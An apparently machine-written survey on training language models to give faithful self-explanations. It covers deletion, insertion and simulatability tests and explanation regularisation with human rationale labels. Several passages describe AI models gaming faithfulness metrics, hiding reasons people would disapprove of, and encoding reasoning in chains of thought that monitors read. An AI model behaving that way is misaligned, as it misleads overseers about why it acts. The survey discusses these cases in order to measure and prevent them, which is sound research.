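# Training language models to give faithful explanations without token-level rationale labels

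## What a faithful explanation is, and what token labels are

A language model is a neural network that produces text. When asked why it called a film review positive or advised against a loan, it writes a fluent explanation. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reports what drove the answer. Fluency is poor evidence of faithfulness, because models learn to write reasons from the reasons that people write, and ordinary training never compares the model's reasons with the computation behind its answer.

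One way to train a model to give better explanations is to have people mark, word by word, the evidence in each training text. These marks are called *token-level rationale labels*. A rationale is the part of a text that someone gives as evidence for a prediction, and a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit. Labeling is slow, and the labels record what a person finds convincing, which may have little to do with what led to the model's prediction. Other training methods don't require these labels.

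### One review, explained three ways

Suppose a model classifies the review "The plot is thin, but the lead actor is superb" as positive. The shortest explanation is a *highlight* of the word "superb". The model can also write a *self-explanation* in free text after its answer, such as "The praise for the lead actor outweighs the complaint about the plot." Or it can write a *chain of thought*, reasoning that comes before the answer, such as "The review opens with a complaint. Then it turns to praise, and the praise is stronger. So the sentiment is positive." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis-style survey that also presents new methods, treats highlights, free text and chains of thought separately because researchers assess and improve each of them differently.

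Highlights are easy to check, since anyone can delete the highlighted words and run the model again, but they can't express some reasons. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, give an example with two sentences. The first describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the second says a young mother is playing with her daughter. The second may or may not be true given the first, because a woman need not be a mother and a child need not be a daughter. Highlighting words in the two sentences can't express that reasoning. Free text can, but it often uses words that aren't in the input, so the delete-and-rerun check no longer applies directly, as *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out.

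### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

If "superb" is deleted from the review, the model might still predict "positive" with almost the same probability, yet switch to "negative" when only "actor" is deleted. (Perhaps most of the training reviews that mentioned actors were favourable.) For this model, the highlight *superb* is plausible but unfaithful. The highlight *actor* would be faithful, though it would convince hardly anyone. A different model might rely on "superb" as a reader would, and then the highlight *superb* would be both plausible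 and faithful. Since both models can come with the same highlight, nobody can tell from the highlight alone whether it is faithful.

Real models do this too. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" (it may or may not follow) a probability of 99.8%. When they added the word "greyish" before "building", the model gave "entailment" (it does follow) a probability of 93.8%. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Most readers would accept that explanation, but the man was also sweeping the ground in the original sentence, so the sweeping cannot account for the change. The added word caused the change, and the explanation doesn't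 mention it.

Citations have the same weakness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model already had the answer from its training and found a matching document afterwards. The output looks the same whether or not this happened. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

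The harm from an unfaithful explanation depends on who relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning. They also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as proof that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is arbitrary.

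That thought experiment rules out only one kind of usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Random highlights would be of little use for this, since they carry no information about which change to the text would change the answer. Helping an observer predict the model's behavior is a narrower requirement than helping people with their work, and it can be measured.

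Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some input will always reveal a mismatch between the two. They suggest that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs. A training method can therefore reasonably aim to raise a faithfulness score, but not to guarantee that its explanations are completely faithful.

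### Why there is no answer key

Supervised training normally uses labels that are correct for any model, such as a label marking a review as positive. Faithful explanations can't be labeled this way, because the right explanation depends on how a particular model reached its output.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, did so to be helpful or to take credit. If a model answers "to be helpful" but switches to "to take credit" when "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention that word, because it is the only difference between the two inputs. A second model might answer "to be helpful" both times. The word did not change that model's answer, so an explanation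 that cites it as the reason would be wrong. Cheah and colleagues therefore build a separate dataset for each combination of model and task.

Jacovi and Goldberg think experts can't write the labels by hand for each model, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations wouldn't need them. The labels therefore have to come from experiments on the model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, accept the same constraint and blank out each word of a text in turn to see which one the model's own prediction depends on most. They call the resulting labels "pseudo-faithful", which is sensibly cautious. The labels can also go out of date, because training changes the model. A word that flipped its answer at the start may no longer do so at the end, a problem Cheah and colleagues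 acknowledge in their own set-up.

Researchers disagree about how much such experiments establish. Some hold that tests on inputs and outputs measure only self-consistency, because they don't examine the inside of the network. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) reply in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that if changing a word changes the output, the model's reasoning does depend on that word in that context. That seems right, but the test doesn't show how the word affected the output.

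*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that introspection is unlikely because a model writes its self-explanation by the same process that produced the prediction, with no access to information about that process. It also considers existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because asking for an explanation can change how well the model does the task. The first argument gives a reason to expect unfaithful explanations from a model that hasn't been trained to explain itself faithfully, but it doesn't show that training cannot make explanations match the model's behaviour. The second implies that a test may not measure how the model behaves when it isn't asked for an explanation.

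### Explaining the answer and causing it

A chain of thought also raises the question of whether the model used it. Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish *explanatory faithfulness*, where the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, from *causal faithfulness*, which also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning. The plain definition of a faithful explanation, that it reports what drove the answer, corresponds to explanatory faithfulness.

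In the review example, the free-text sentence about the lead actor cannot be causally faithful, because the model wrote it after answering, but it can still be an accurate report. Changing "the praise is stronger" to "the complaint is stronger" in the chain of thought and letting the model continue to an answer tests whether the written reasoning affects that answer. If the model still answers "positive", the written reasoning made no difference at that step.

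Dependence alone does not make the reasoning informative, however. Siegel and colleagues note that models could come to use words differently from people, either through gradual drift or because some pressure in training favours a hidden code. If a model answers "positive" whenever its chain of thought contains the word "turns", the answer depends on the text, but a reader still comes away with the wrong reason. Dependence may also be hard to obtain on the many tasks that a capable model can solve without writing anything down first. Siegel and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure dependence and informativeness separately, and a training method that improves one may not improve the other.

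### What a token-level label looks like

For the invented review, a person's labels might be these, with 1 for evidence and 0 for everything else:

| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | lead | actor | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Another person might mark "lead actor is superb". If the model splits "superb" into two pieces, both pieces get a 1.

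The people who make such labels are mostly crowd workers and freelancers. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators read sentences from film reviews, chose a sentiment for each, and clicked on every word they took as evidence for it. For *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork to mark whole reviews, and medical professionals to mark reports of clinical trials.

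Token labels depend on the instructions given to annotators. The earlier annotators of the film reviews in *ERASER* did not necessarily mark all the evidence, and their marks cover about 9% of each training review. In 50 reviews that were marked exhaustively, the marks cover 19%. A 0 can therefore mean either that a word is not evidence or that the annotator had already marked enough. In e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like the one about the swing, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence when the correct label was "neutral", but nothing requires a model to rely only on that sentence.

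More importantly, annotators mark words without considering how any particular model used them. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes how workers on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, highlighted the words that justify the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human marks as a measure of plausibility, and say that it does not establish whether the model relied on those words. If the model that relied on "actor" is trained on the table above, it may learn to display *superb* while still relying on "actor".

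### Loss, penalty, fine-tuning, reward

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower a *loss*, a number that is large when the output is bad. A common loss for the review is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90, 0.693 at 0.50, and 2.303 at 0.10. The training program computes which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss, makes them, and repeats this over many examples.

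A *penalty term* is something extra added to the loss in order to discourage a property other than wrong answers. Suppose the model has to classify the review from whichever words it keeps, and each kept word adds a fixed charge λ:

total loss = −ln(probability of the correct label) + λ × (number of words kept)

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 with all ten words and 0.80 with "superb" alone. With λ at 0.01, the total losses are 0.205 and 0.233, so keeping all ten words is better. With λ at 0.03, they are 0.405 and 0.253, so keeping only "superb" is better. No human marked any words in either case. The designer's choice of λ determined the length of the rationale, and the formula doesn't measure whether a reader would find the remaining word sensible.

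*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a text to reproduce, and the loss falls as the model gives that text a higher probability. Doi and colleagues use prompts that contain a text such as "I hate waking up early", the model's own classification of it as "negative", and a request for the most important word. The target in this example is "hate". If the target came from a crowd worker, the procedure would be the same, but it would train the model for plausibility instead of faithfulness.

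*Reinforcement learning* needs no target text. The model writes several explanations for the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Cheah and colleagues generate sixteen explanations per prompt. An explanation scores 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. This method suits problems without an answer key because the program computes the score from the model's behaviour alone. However, training reinforces any behaviour that scores well. If nine insertions in ten had no effect, a model that never mentioned them would score 1 nine times in ten, so the researchers balance the two cases in their data.

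Developers who want to train a model to give faithful explanations must first choose a test of faithfulness, because otherwise the loss or reward will define it by accident. They must then decide whether human labels are worth buying. If a few words of the input are enough of an explanation, developers can either make the model predict from selected words, with a sparsity penalty for each word as in the formula above, or keep the model intact and penalise its output probabilities or its attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed. If users need written explanations, developers can either fine-tune on examples built from the model's own behaviour or reward explanations that let an observer predict that behaviour. If people will oversee the model by reading its chain of thought, developers must also decide whether to train the answer to depend on it. The budget and the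 degree of access to the model determine which of these options are feasible.

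## Choosing a test of faithfulness before choosing a loss

Most ways of training a model to explain itself turn a test of explanations into a training objective. Cheah and colleagues built their reward from a test that inserts words. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does the same with a test in which a second model tries to predict the first model's answers. An explanation can score well on either test for a bad reason.

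Siegel and colleagues (2025) give the example of an early insertion test that checked only whether explanations mention the words that changed an answer. A model trained on that score could learn to repeat its whole input as the explanation, since the input always contains the decisive word. It would get a perfect score without showing which words mattered. Developers therefore need to know how a model could game a test before they build a loss from it. The weaknesses differ between tests of highlights and tests of written explanations.

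### Keeping the highlight, then deleting it

The two standard measures for highlights come from the *ERASER* collection. Both start from the class that the model predicts on the full text, and both record how far the probability of that class falls when some of the words are gone:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

Suppose a model reads the review "The plot is thin, but the lead actor is superb" and the explanation highlights "superb". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.80 on "superb" alone, and 0.62 on the other nine words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the word is nearly enough to support the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28, so removing the word weakens the prediction considerably. The model that relies on "actor" might instead give 0.90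 on the full review, 0.55 on "superb" alone, and 0.88 with "superb" deleted. The same highlight then has a sufficiency of 0.35 and a comprehensiveness of 0.02, and both scores are evidence that it is unfaithful to that model.

Papers use different sign conventions for sufficiency. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which extends the two measures to written explanations of images, keeps the convention above, where low sufficiency is good. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) counts a negative fall as zero and reports one minus the fall, so 0.10 becomes 0.90 and high is good. Anyone who copies a sufficiency term into a loss should check which convention the source uses, since the wrong sign would train the model to choose useless words.

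Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness discourages long highlights. If the highlight is the entire text, sufficiency is exactly zero and comprehensiveness is usually near its maximum. The scores are meaningful only when highlights have a fixed length or another term in the loss penalizes each highlighted word.

A low comprehensiveness score is easy to misread when a text repeats its evidence. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment that contains two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator marked. The marked words were enough for the model to recognise an attack, but deleting them lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other attack remained. The low score correctly shows that the highlight is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the marked words had no influence.

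### Fragments are unlike the training texts

Both measures have a more serious defect. The model learned from whole reviews, so its output on a one-word input such as "superb" may have little to do with how it processed the sentence that the word came from.

In one example from Carton and colleagues, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" on it in the second. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", the words that conflict. When the model was given only those two words, the probability of its prediction fell by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to learn that sitting and lying conflict. That may be right, but the model could also have used the conflict in the full sentences and had no sensible response to a two-word fragment, and the sufficiency score can't distinguish between these explanations.

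The opposite error comes from a model's default answer. Carton and colleagues' attack classifier predicts "no attack" even when the input is empty, so an empty highlight for the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency on their scale.

Their remedy is to measure how far the probability falls on an empty input and to use that fall as the yardstick. On a scale where 1 is best, the normalised scores come to:

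normalised sufficiency = 1 − (fall with the rationale only) ÷ (fall with an empty input)

normalised comprehensiveness = (fall without the rationale) ÷ (fall with an empty input)

Suppose the review model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 on an empty input, 0.40 lower than the 0.90 it gives on the full review. The highlight *superb* then has a normalised sufficiency of 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. If the model instead gave "positive" 0.78 on an empty input, the same raw sufficiency of 0.10 would normalise to 0.17, because the word alone would raise the probability only from 0.78 to 0.80. When Carton and colleagues rescaled their results this way, the highlights for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty input.

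Normalising corrects for the default answer, but fragments still differ from the texts the model was trained on. Random masking reduces this difference by deleting random words from some training examples and keeping the labels, so that the model learns to handle incomplete texts. But masking also changes the model, so the resulting scores describe the model trained on masked texts. Some of its training examples will also have lost the words that justified their labels.

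Carton and colleagues also trained models on rationale-only text and measured their accuracy, which shows whether the highlighted words contain enough information for *some* model to learn the task. They call this a rationale's "potential" fidelity, as opposed to its "incidental" fidelity to a model that wasn't trained on such text. Potential fidelity is useful for judging a set of highlights, but it doesn't test the model whose prediction needs explaining.

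Optimising for a score can also exploit the mismatch between fragments and full texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises whether an input is a full text, a rationale by itself, or a text with its rationale removed, and adjusts the output to improve the score. Predictions and highlights on ordinary texts don't change. On *ERASER*'s clinical-trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of one set of highlights from 0.13 to 0.61, while the F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. For highlights chosen at random, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65.

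The detector in that experiment was deliberate, but a network trained directly on the two measures could learn something similar without anybody intending it, since fragments are easy to tell from sentences. Normalising would offer little protection, because an empty input is even easier to recognise. A developer who trains on deletion scores should therefore also evaluate the model with a test that leaves the text whole.

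### Adding a word or a cue

Insertion tests leave the original text mostly intact. The tester runs the model on a question, adds something to the question, such as the word "secretly", and runs the model again in a fresh context. *Influence* is whether the answer changed, and *mention* is whether the new explanation cites the addition.

The addition can be a single word. Siegel and colleagues (2025) inserted random adjectives and adverbs and had a language model rate how natural the results sounded. Even the top-rated fifth contained many odd sentences, so they kept only the top twentieth. The addition can also be a *cue*, a piece of text that points to one of the answers. Hase and Potts used cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and limited every question to two options, so that any change of answer was either toward the cue or away from it.

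Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions and gets these counts:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Influential** | 30 | 20 |
| **Not influential** | 10 | 40 |

The early test, which Siegel and colleagues call the Counterfactual Test, uses only the top row. The explanations mention 30 of the 50 influential insertions, so the score is 0.60. *Plain agreement* is the share of insertions that are either influential and mentioned or neither, which is (30 + 40)/100 = 0.70.

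*G-mean* is the square root of the product of two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, 30/50 = 0.60. The true-negative rate is the share of non-influential insertions that they leave out, 40/50 = 0.80. G-mean is therefore √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.69.

*Phi-CCT* is the correlation between influence and mention. For a two-by-two table it is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

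phi = (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 0.41

Three strategies that use no knowledge of what influenced the answer show how far to trust each number:

| Score | Model above | Always mention | Never mention | Mention half at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Test | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Plain agreement | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| G-mean | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
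| Phi-CCT | 0.41 | 0 by convention | 0 by convention | 0.00 |

A policy of always mentioning the insertion scores better than the real model on the Counterfactual Test but worse on every other measure. Its phi is strictly undefined (0/0) because mention never varies, but researchers count it as zero. A G-mean of 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because mentioning insertions at random can score 0.50.

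Siegel and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a definition. They call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it while mention and influence are statistically independent. They prove that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, meaning that a model can score perfectly even if its mentions carry no information about influence, and that Phi-CCT is at most 0-gameable.

Explanations can score well on the Counterfactual Test by repeating much of the input, even without any attempt to game it. In Siegel and colleagues (2024), Llama 2 70B failed to mention 24% of influential insertions on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and 29% on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Its explanations therefore scored slightly better on ECQA, but they were long there and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most insertions, influential or not. The correlation between influence and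 mention was only 0.08 on ECQA, against 0.41 on e-SNLI.

That correlation measured influence by how far the model's probabilities shifted. A yes-or-no measure counts a move from 49% to 51% as influential and ignores a move from 1% to 49%, which seems backwards. Over a large dataset, though, the choice of measure makes little difference. Siegel and colleagues found a year later that Phi-CCT, which needs only the answers, accounts for 92% of the variance in the version based on probabilities. This helps when testing commercial models, whose probabilities are often unavailable.

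### When influential insertions are rare

The example above has equal numbers of influential and non-influential insertions, but most random insertions do nothing. On ComVE, where the model picks out the sentence that violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The balance affects the scores very differently. If TPR is the true-positive rate, FPR is the share of non-influential insertions that explanations mention, and k is the ratio of influential to non-influential insertions, then, as Siegel and colleagues (2025) derive:

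phi = √k (TPR − FPR) ÷ √[(k·TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

If the explanations stay as good as before, with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.20, phi is 0.41 when half of the insertions are influential, 0.28 when a tenth are, and 0.12 at ComVE's 1.4%. G-mean is 0.69 in all three cases. Plain agreement behaves worst. When a tenth of the insertions are influential, this model scores 78%, while a model that never mentions the insertion scores 90%.

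A low phi may therefore reflect the choice of insertions more than the quality of the explanations. When influential insertions are rare, shorter explanations also tend to get a higher phi, because most of the insertions a long explanation mentions had no influence. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored better when told to be concise than when told to be comprehensive. To fix this, Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC. They request explanations at several lengths, plot the TPR against the FPR for each, and measure the area under the resulting outline. An uninformative model gets 0.5 regardless of how many insertions are influential. Hase and Potts chose G-mean for a similar reason. For example, on a set of general-knowledge questions, their training cues flipped gpt-oss-120b's answers 35% of the time and their test cues only 16%, so any score that depends on how often cues flip answers would have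 been hard to compare.

Training also needs a score for each explanation, and neither a correlation nor a G-mean can be computed from one example. Cheah and colleagues use plain agreement as the reward, so training optimizes a different measure from the Phi-CCT they report, though the two are related.

Sampling also complicates the test. Siegel and colleagues and Cheah and colleagues always take the model's most probable output, so a changed answer can't be an accident of sampling. Models in use often sample their answers, so nobody can tell whether a particular answer came from the cue or would have appeared anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses proportions instead. If a model gives the cued answer 70% of the time with the cue and 40% without it, the cue accounts for at least 30 of the 70 percentage points, or 43% of the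 cued answers. The share could be higher because the cue may have driven some answers the other way, which hides part of its effect. A monitor that reads the chains of thought should then flag at least 43% of the cued answers. If it flags 30%, its true-positive rate counts as 0.30/0.43 = 0.70.

The method of detecting a mention is also crude. Siegel and colleagues search the explanation for the inserted word or its stem, which misses synonyms and accepts nonsensical sentences that happen to contain the word. They point out that a model trained on such a score might learn to list adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts only those.

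### Predicting the model's other answers

Other tests measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers, without checking for particular words. Researchers call this property *simulatability* and call the observer, usually another language model, the *simulator*.

In the simplest version, the simulator predicts the answer that the explanation is about. The problem with this is *leakage*, where the explanation reveals the answer. If one of the options is "exhaustion" and the explanation includes the words "you are likely to be exhausted", the simulator can guess the answer without understanding anything about the model. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that even human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. Leakage inflates the score, though they don't regard it as a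 fault, since a good explanation will often make the answer obvious.

To adjust for leakage, they first classify an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups, they measure how much adding the explanation raises the simulator's accuracy over the question alone. Then they average the two gains with equal weight. If 900 leaking explanations raise accuracy by 30 points and 100 non-leaking ones raise it by 2, the plain average is 27.2 points and the adjusted score is 16. Equal weighting keeps the larger group from dominating the score, but it also means that a few non-leaking explanations can change the score a lot.

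*Counterfactual* simulatability is another way to deal with leakage. The simulator predicts the model's answer to a changed question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues call the share of such expectations that prove correct *precision*, and they also measure *generality*, the variety of questions to which an explanation applies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right about half the time. Precision didn't correlate with plausibility, so training on human approval probably wouldn't raise it.

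To check the test itself, Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had *not* chosen. Precision dropped from 83% to 38%, as it should if the test works.

Explanations can still get undeserved credit after the question is changed. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) give the example of an explanation that is just a calculus lesson. If the model is good at calculus, the lesson will help a simulator predict its answers, though it contains no information about the model. They therefore used questions without an objectively correct answer, and never gave the simulator an explanation of the item it had to predict. Under these conditions, none of the explanation methods they tried beat a control with no explanations. Both models they explained were small even for 2023.

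In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how much of the gain comes from information about the task by using one model's chains of thought to predict other models' answers. Chains of thought from Llama-3-8B raised exact predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So roughly three quarters of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. The remainder is better evidence of self-explanation. A training method that raised only the shared part would teach the model to give useful information about the task rather than to explain its own answers.

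### Normalized Simulatability Gain

The most extensive recent test of this kind is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The simulator receives the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. Since it has the original answer both times, an explanation that merely restates the answer gains nothing. The score is the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

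Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, or 30%. A negative value means that the explanations lowered accuracy.

The related questions came from real records, because inserting words or inventing edits often produces inputs that would never occur. The datasets cover subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about road accidents. The questions in each pair differ in at most two features, so two patients might differ only in age and cholesterol. The study used 7,000 pairs, 18 models (the newest from late 2025) and five simulators.

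Every model's explanations helped, with a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. This fits the gap that Hong and Roth found, and suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

Between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction, with the smallest models doing worst. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Such failures were not especially common when sex, race or age changed. In the income data, they were most common when education changed, by a factor of about 1.4. The paper attributes this to models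 having trouble putting into words how they use the features that matter most. If that is right, training might help.

These percentages depend on the simulator and on the changed questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. The stronger one gained less because it already predicted well without them. Simulators also tended to repeat the model's original answer as their prediction. A developer comparing a model before and after training should keep the simulator and the questions fixed. Gains reported in different papers can't be compared with each other.

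The choice of task can change which kind of explanation scores higher. In that study, chains of thought and explanations written after the answer did about equally well on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. In Hong and Roth's other study, where the answers came from a passage, chains of thought added 18 to 24 points and explanations written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Naming the most influential word added almost nothing, but naming the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points. A correct one-word highlight can thus score near zero on simulatability because a single word gives the simulator so little information about a different question. Someone training a model to produce highlights would do better to use sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with the precautions above, and keep simulatability for written explanations.

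### Do these tests reach the mechanism?

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object that many such tests measure only *self-consistency*, the agreement of a model's outputs with one another. Two models could give identical answers and explanations on every input a tester tries, even if one works out each answer from the facts in the question and the other matches the question to similar ones from its training data. If both explain that they used the facts, they would get the same score on every test described here, although the second model's explanations are false.

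Parcalabescu and Frank see the use of probabilities as one thing that separates tests of faithfulness from tests of consistency. Later evidence doesn't support putting much weight on that difference, since Phi-CCT, which doesn't use probabilities, closely tracks the version that does.

The best reply is that users can check consistency and act on it. Someone told that their loan application failed because of "low income" wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision. If it would, the explanation is useful to that person, whatever happened inside the network. Mills and colleagues add that a completely faithful and complete explanation would make the model's behaviour predictable, so predictability is a necessary condition. An explanation that fails such a test is wrong or incomplete, while one that passes may still be wrong about the mechanism, but only in ways that made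 no difference on the inputs tested.

This reply is convincing when the tested inputs resemble the ones that matter, but they are least likely to do so when a model has an incentive to conceal something. Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained for both faithfulness scores and human approval could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of the real reason. Inserting random adjectives would rarely reveal that, and the average score could stay high. They suggest also testing models on tasks where they can reach full accuracy only by using information that the instructions forbid.

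## Training on human token labels: what they cost and what they change

Researchers usually train on token-level rationale labels by adding a second loss to the ordinary classification loss. This second loss falls as the model's highlights become more similar to the human ones. They call this *explanation regularisation* and have mostly used it to make classifiers more accurate, on the theory that a model that relies on the right words will make better predictions. Methods that don't use rationale labels have to be judged against it, so it matters what benefit the labels provide.

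### Three ways to use the marks

The simplest target is attention. Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, updates every token's representation with a mix of the other tokens, weighted by *attention weights* that add up to 1. Classifiers such as BERT, a small language model from 2018, make their prediction from one special token at the start of the text, so the attention from that token to each word looks like a ready-made highlight.

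Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, train BERT with this loss:

total loss = classification loss + α × average of (attention share − human mark)²

In the review "The plot is thin, but the lead actor is superb", a person has marked only "superb". If the model gives "actor" 0.60 of its attention, "superb" 0.10, and the other eight words 0.0375 each, the average squared gap between its attention and the human label is 0.118. With α at 10, the value used in the paper, the penalty is 1.18, much larger than the classification loss of 0.105 for a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. If 0.92 of the attention moves to "superb" and the other nine words share the rest, the penalty drops below 0.01. But the penalty applies to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, each of which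 computes its own set of weights, and the other 143 can stay the same.

(There is a small flaw in this formula. Attention shares add up to 1 and human marks don't, so the penalty can't reach zero when a person marks two words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, divide each mark by the number of marked words, which solves the problem.)

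A loss can also compare the marks with attribution scores. One kind that takes little compute is *Input×Gradient*, which multiplies a word's vector by the rate at which the output changes with that vector. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried six ways of measuring the gap between such scores and the marks. One of them, order loss, requires only that marked words outscore unmarked ones. If "superb" is marked and scores 0.3, while "actor" is unmarked and scores 0.5, the loss is (0.3/0.5 − 1)² = 0.16, and it becomes zero once the score for "superb" reaches 0.5. This makes order loss less sensitive to careless annotation. On sentiment, though, the average of the absolute gaps gave the best results on unfamiliar text, and on sentence pairs no measure was consistently best.

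The remaining approach trains a *token classifier*, which predicts the human mark for each word, jointly with the classifier for the whole text. If the two merely share a network, nothing forces the class prediction to depend on the words that the token classifier picks. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, start from a stricter design with a selector and a predictor, where the predictor sees only the selected words:

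total loss = classification loss + λ × average loss for predicting each word's mark

The second term replaces the sparsity penalty that the selector would otherwise need. People mark words only for training, and afterwards the selector identifies them without this help.

### What the labels cost

The largest of the common datasets, e-SNLI, has 549,339 training pairs of sentences. Each pair averages 23.5 tokens, of which annotators marked about six. HateXplain has 20,148 posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, with three annotators per post. Eilertsen and colleagues merge the annotators' highlights by keeping a word if at least half of those who highlighted anything in the post chose it.

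Annotators often disagree. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That number comes from the dataset's creators and may describe agreement about the class of a post rather than about its words. The same paper reports 0.84 for film reviews, but there two people were checking highlights that a language model had already proposed, and it is easier to agree with a suggestion than to mark the same words independently.

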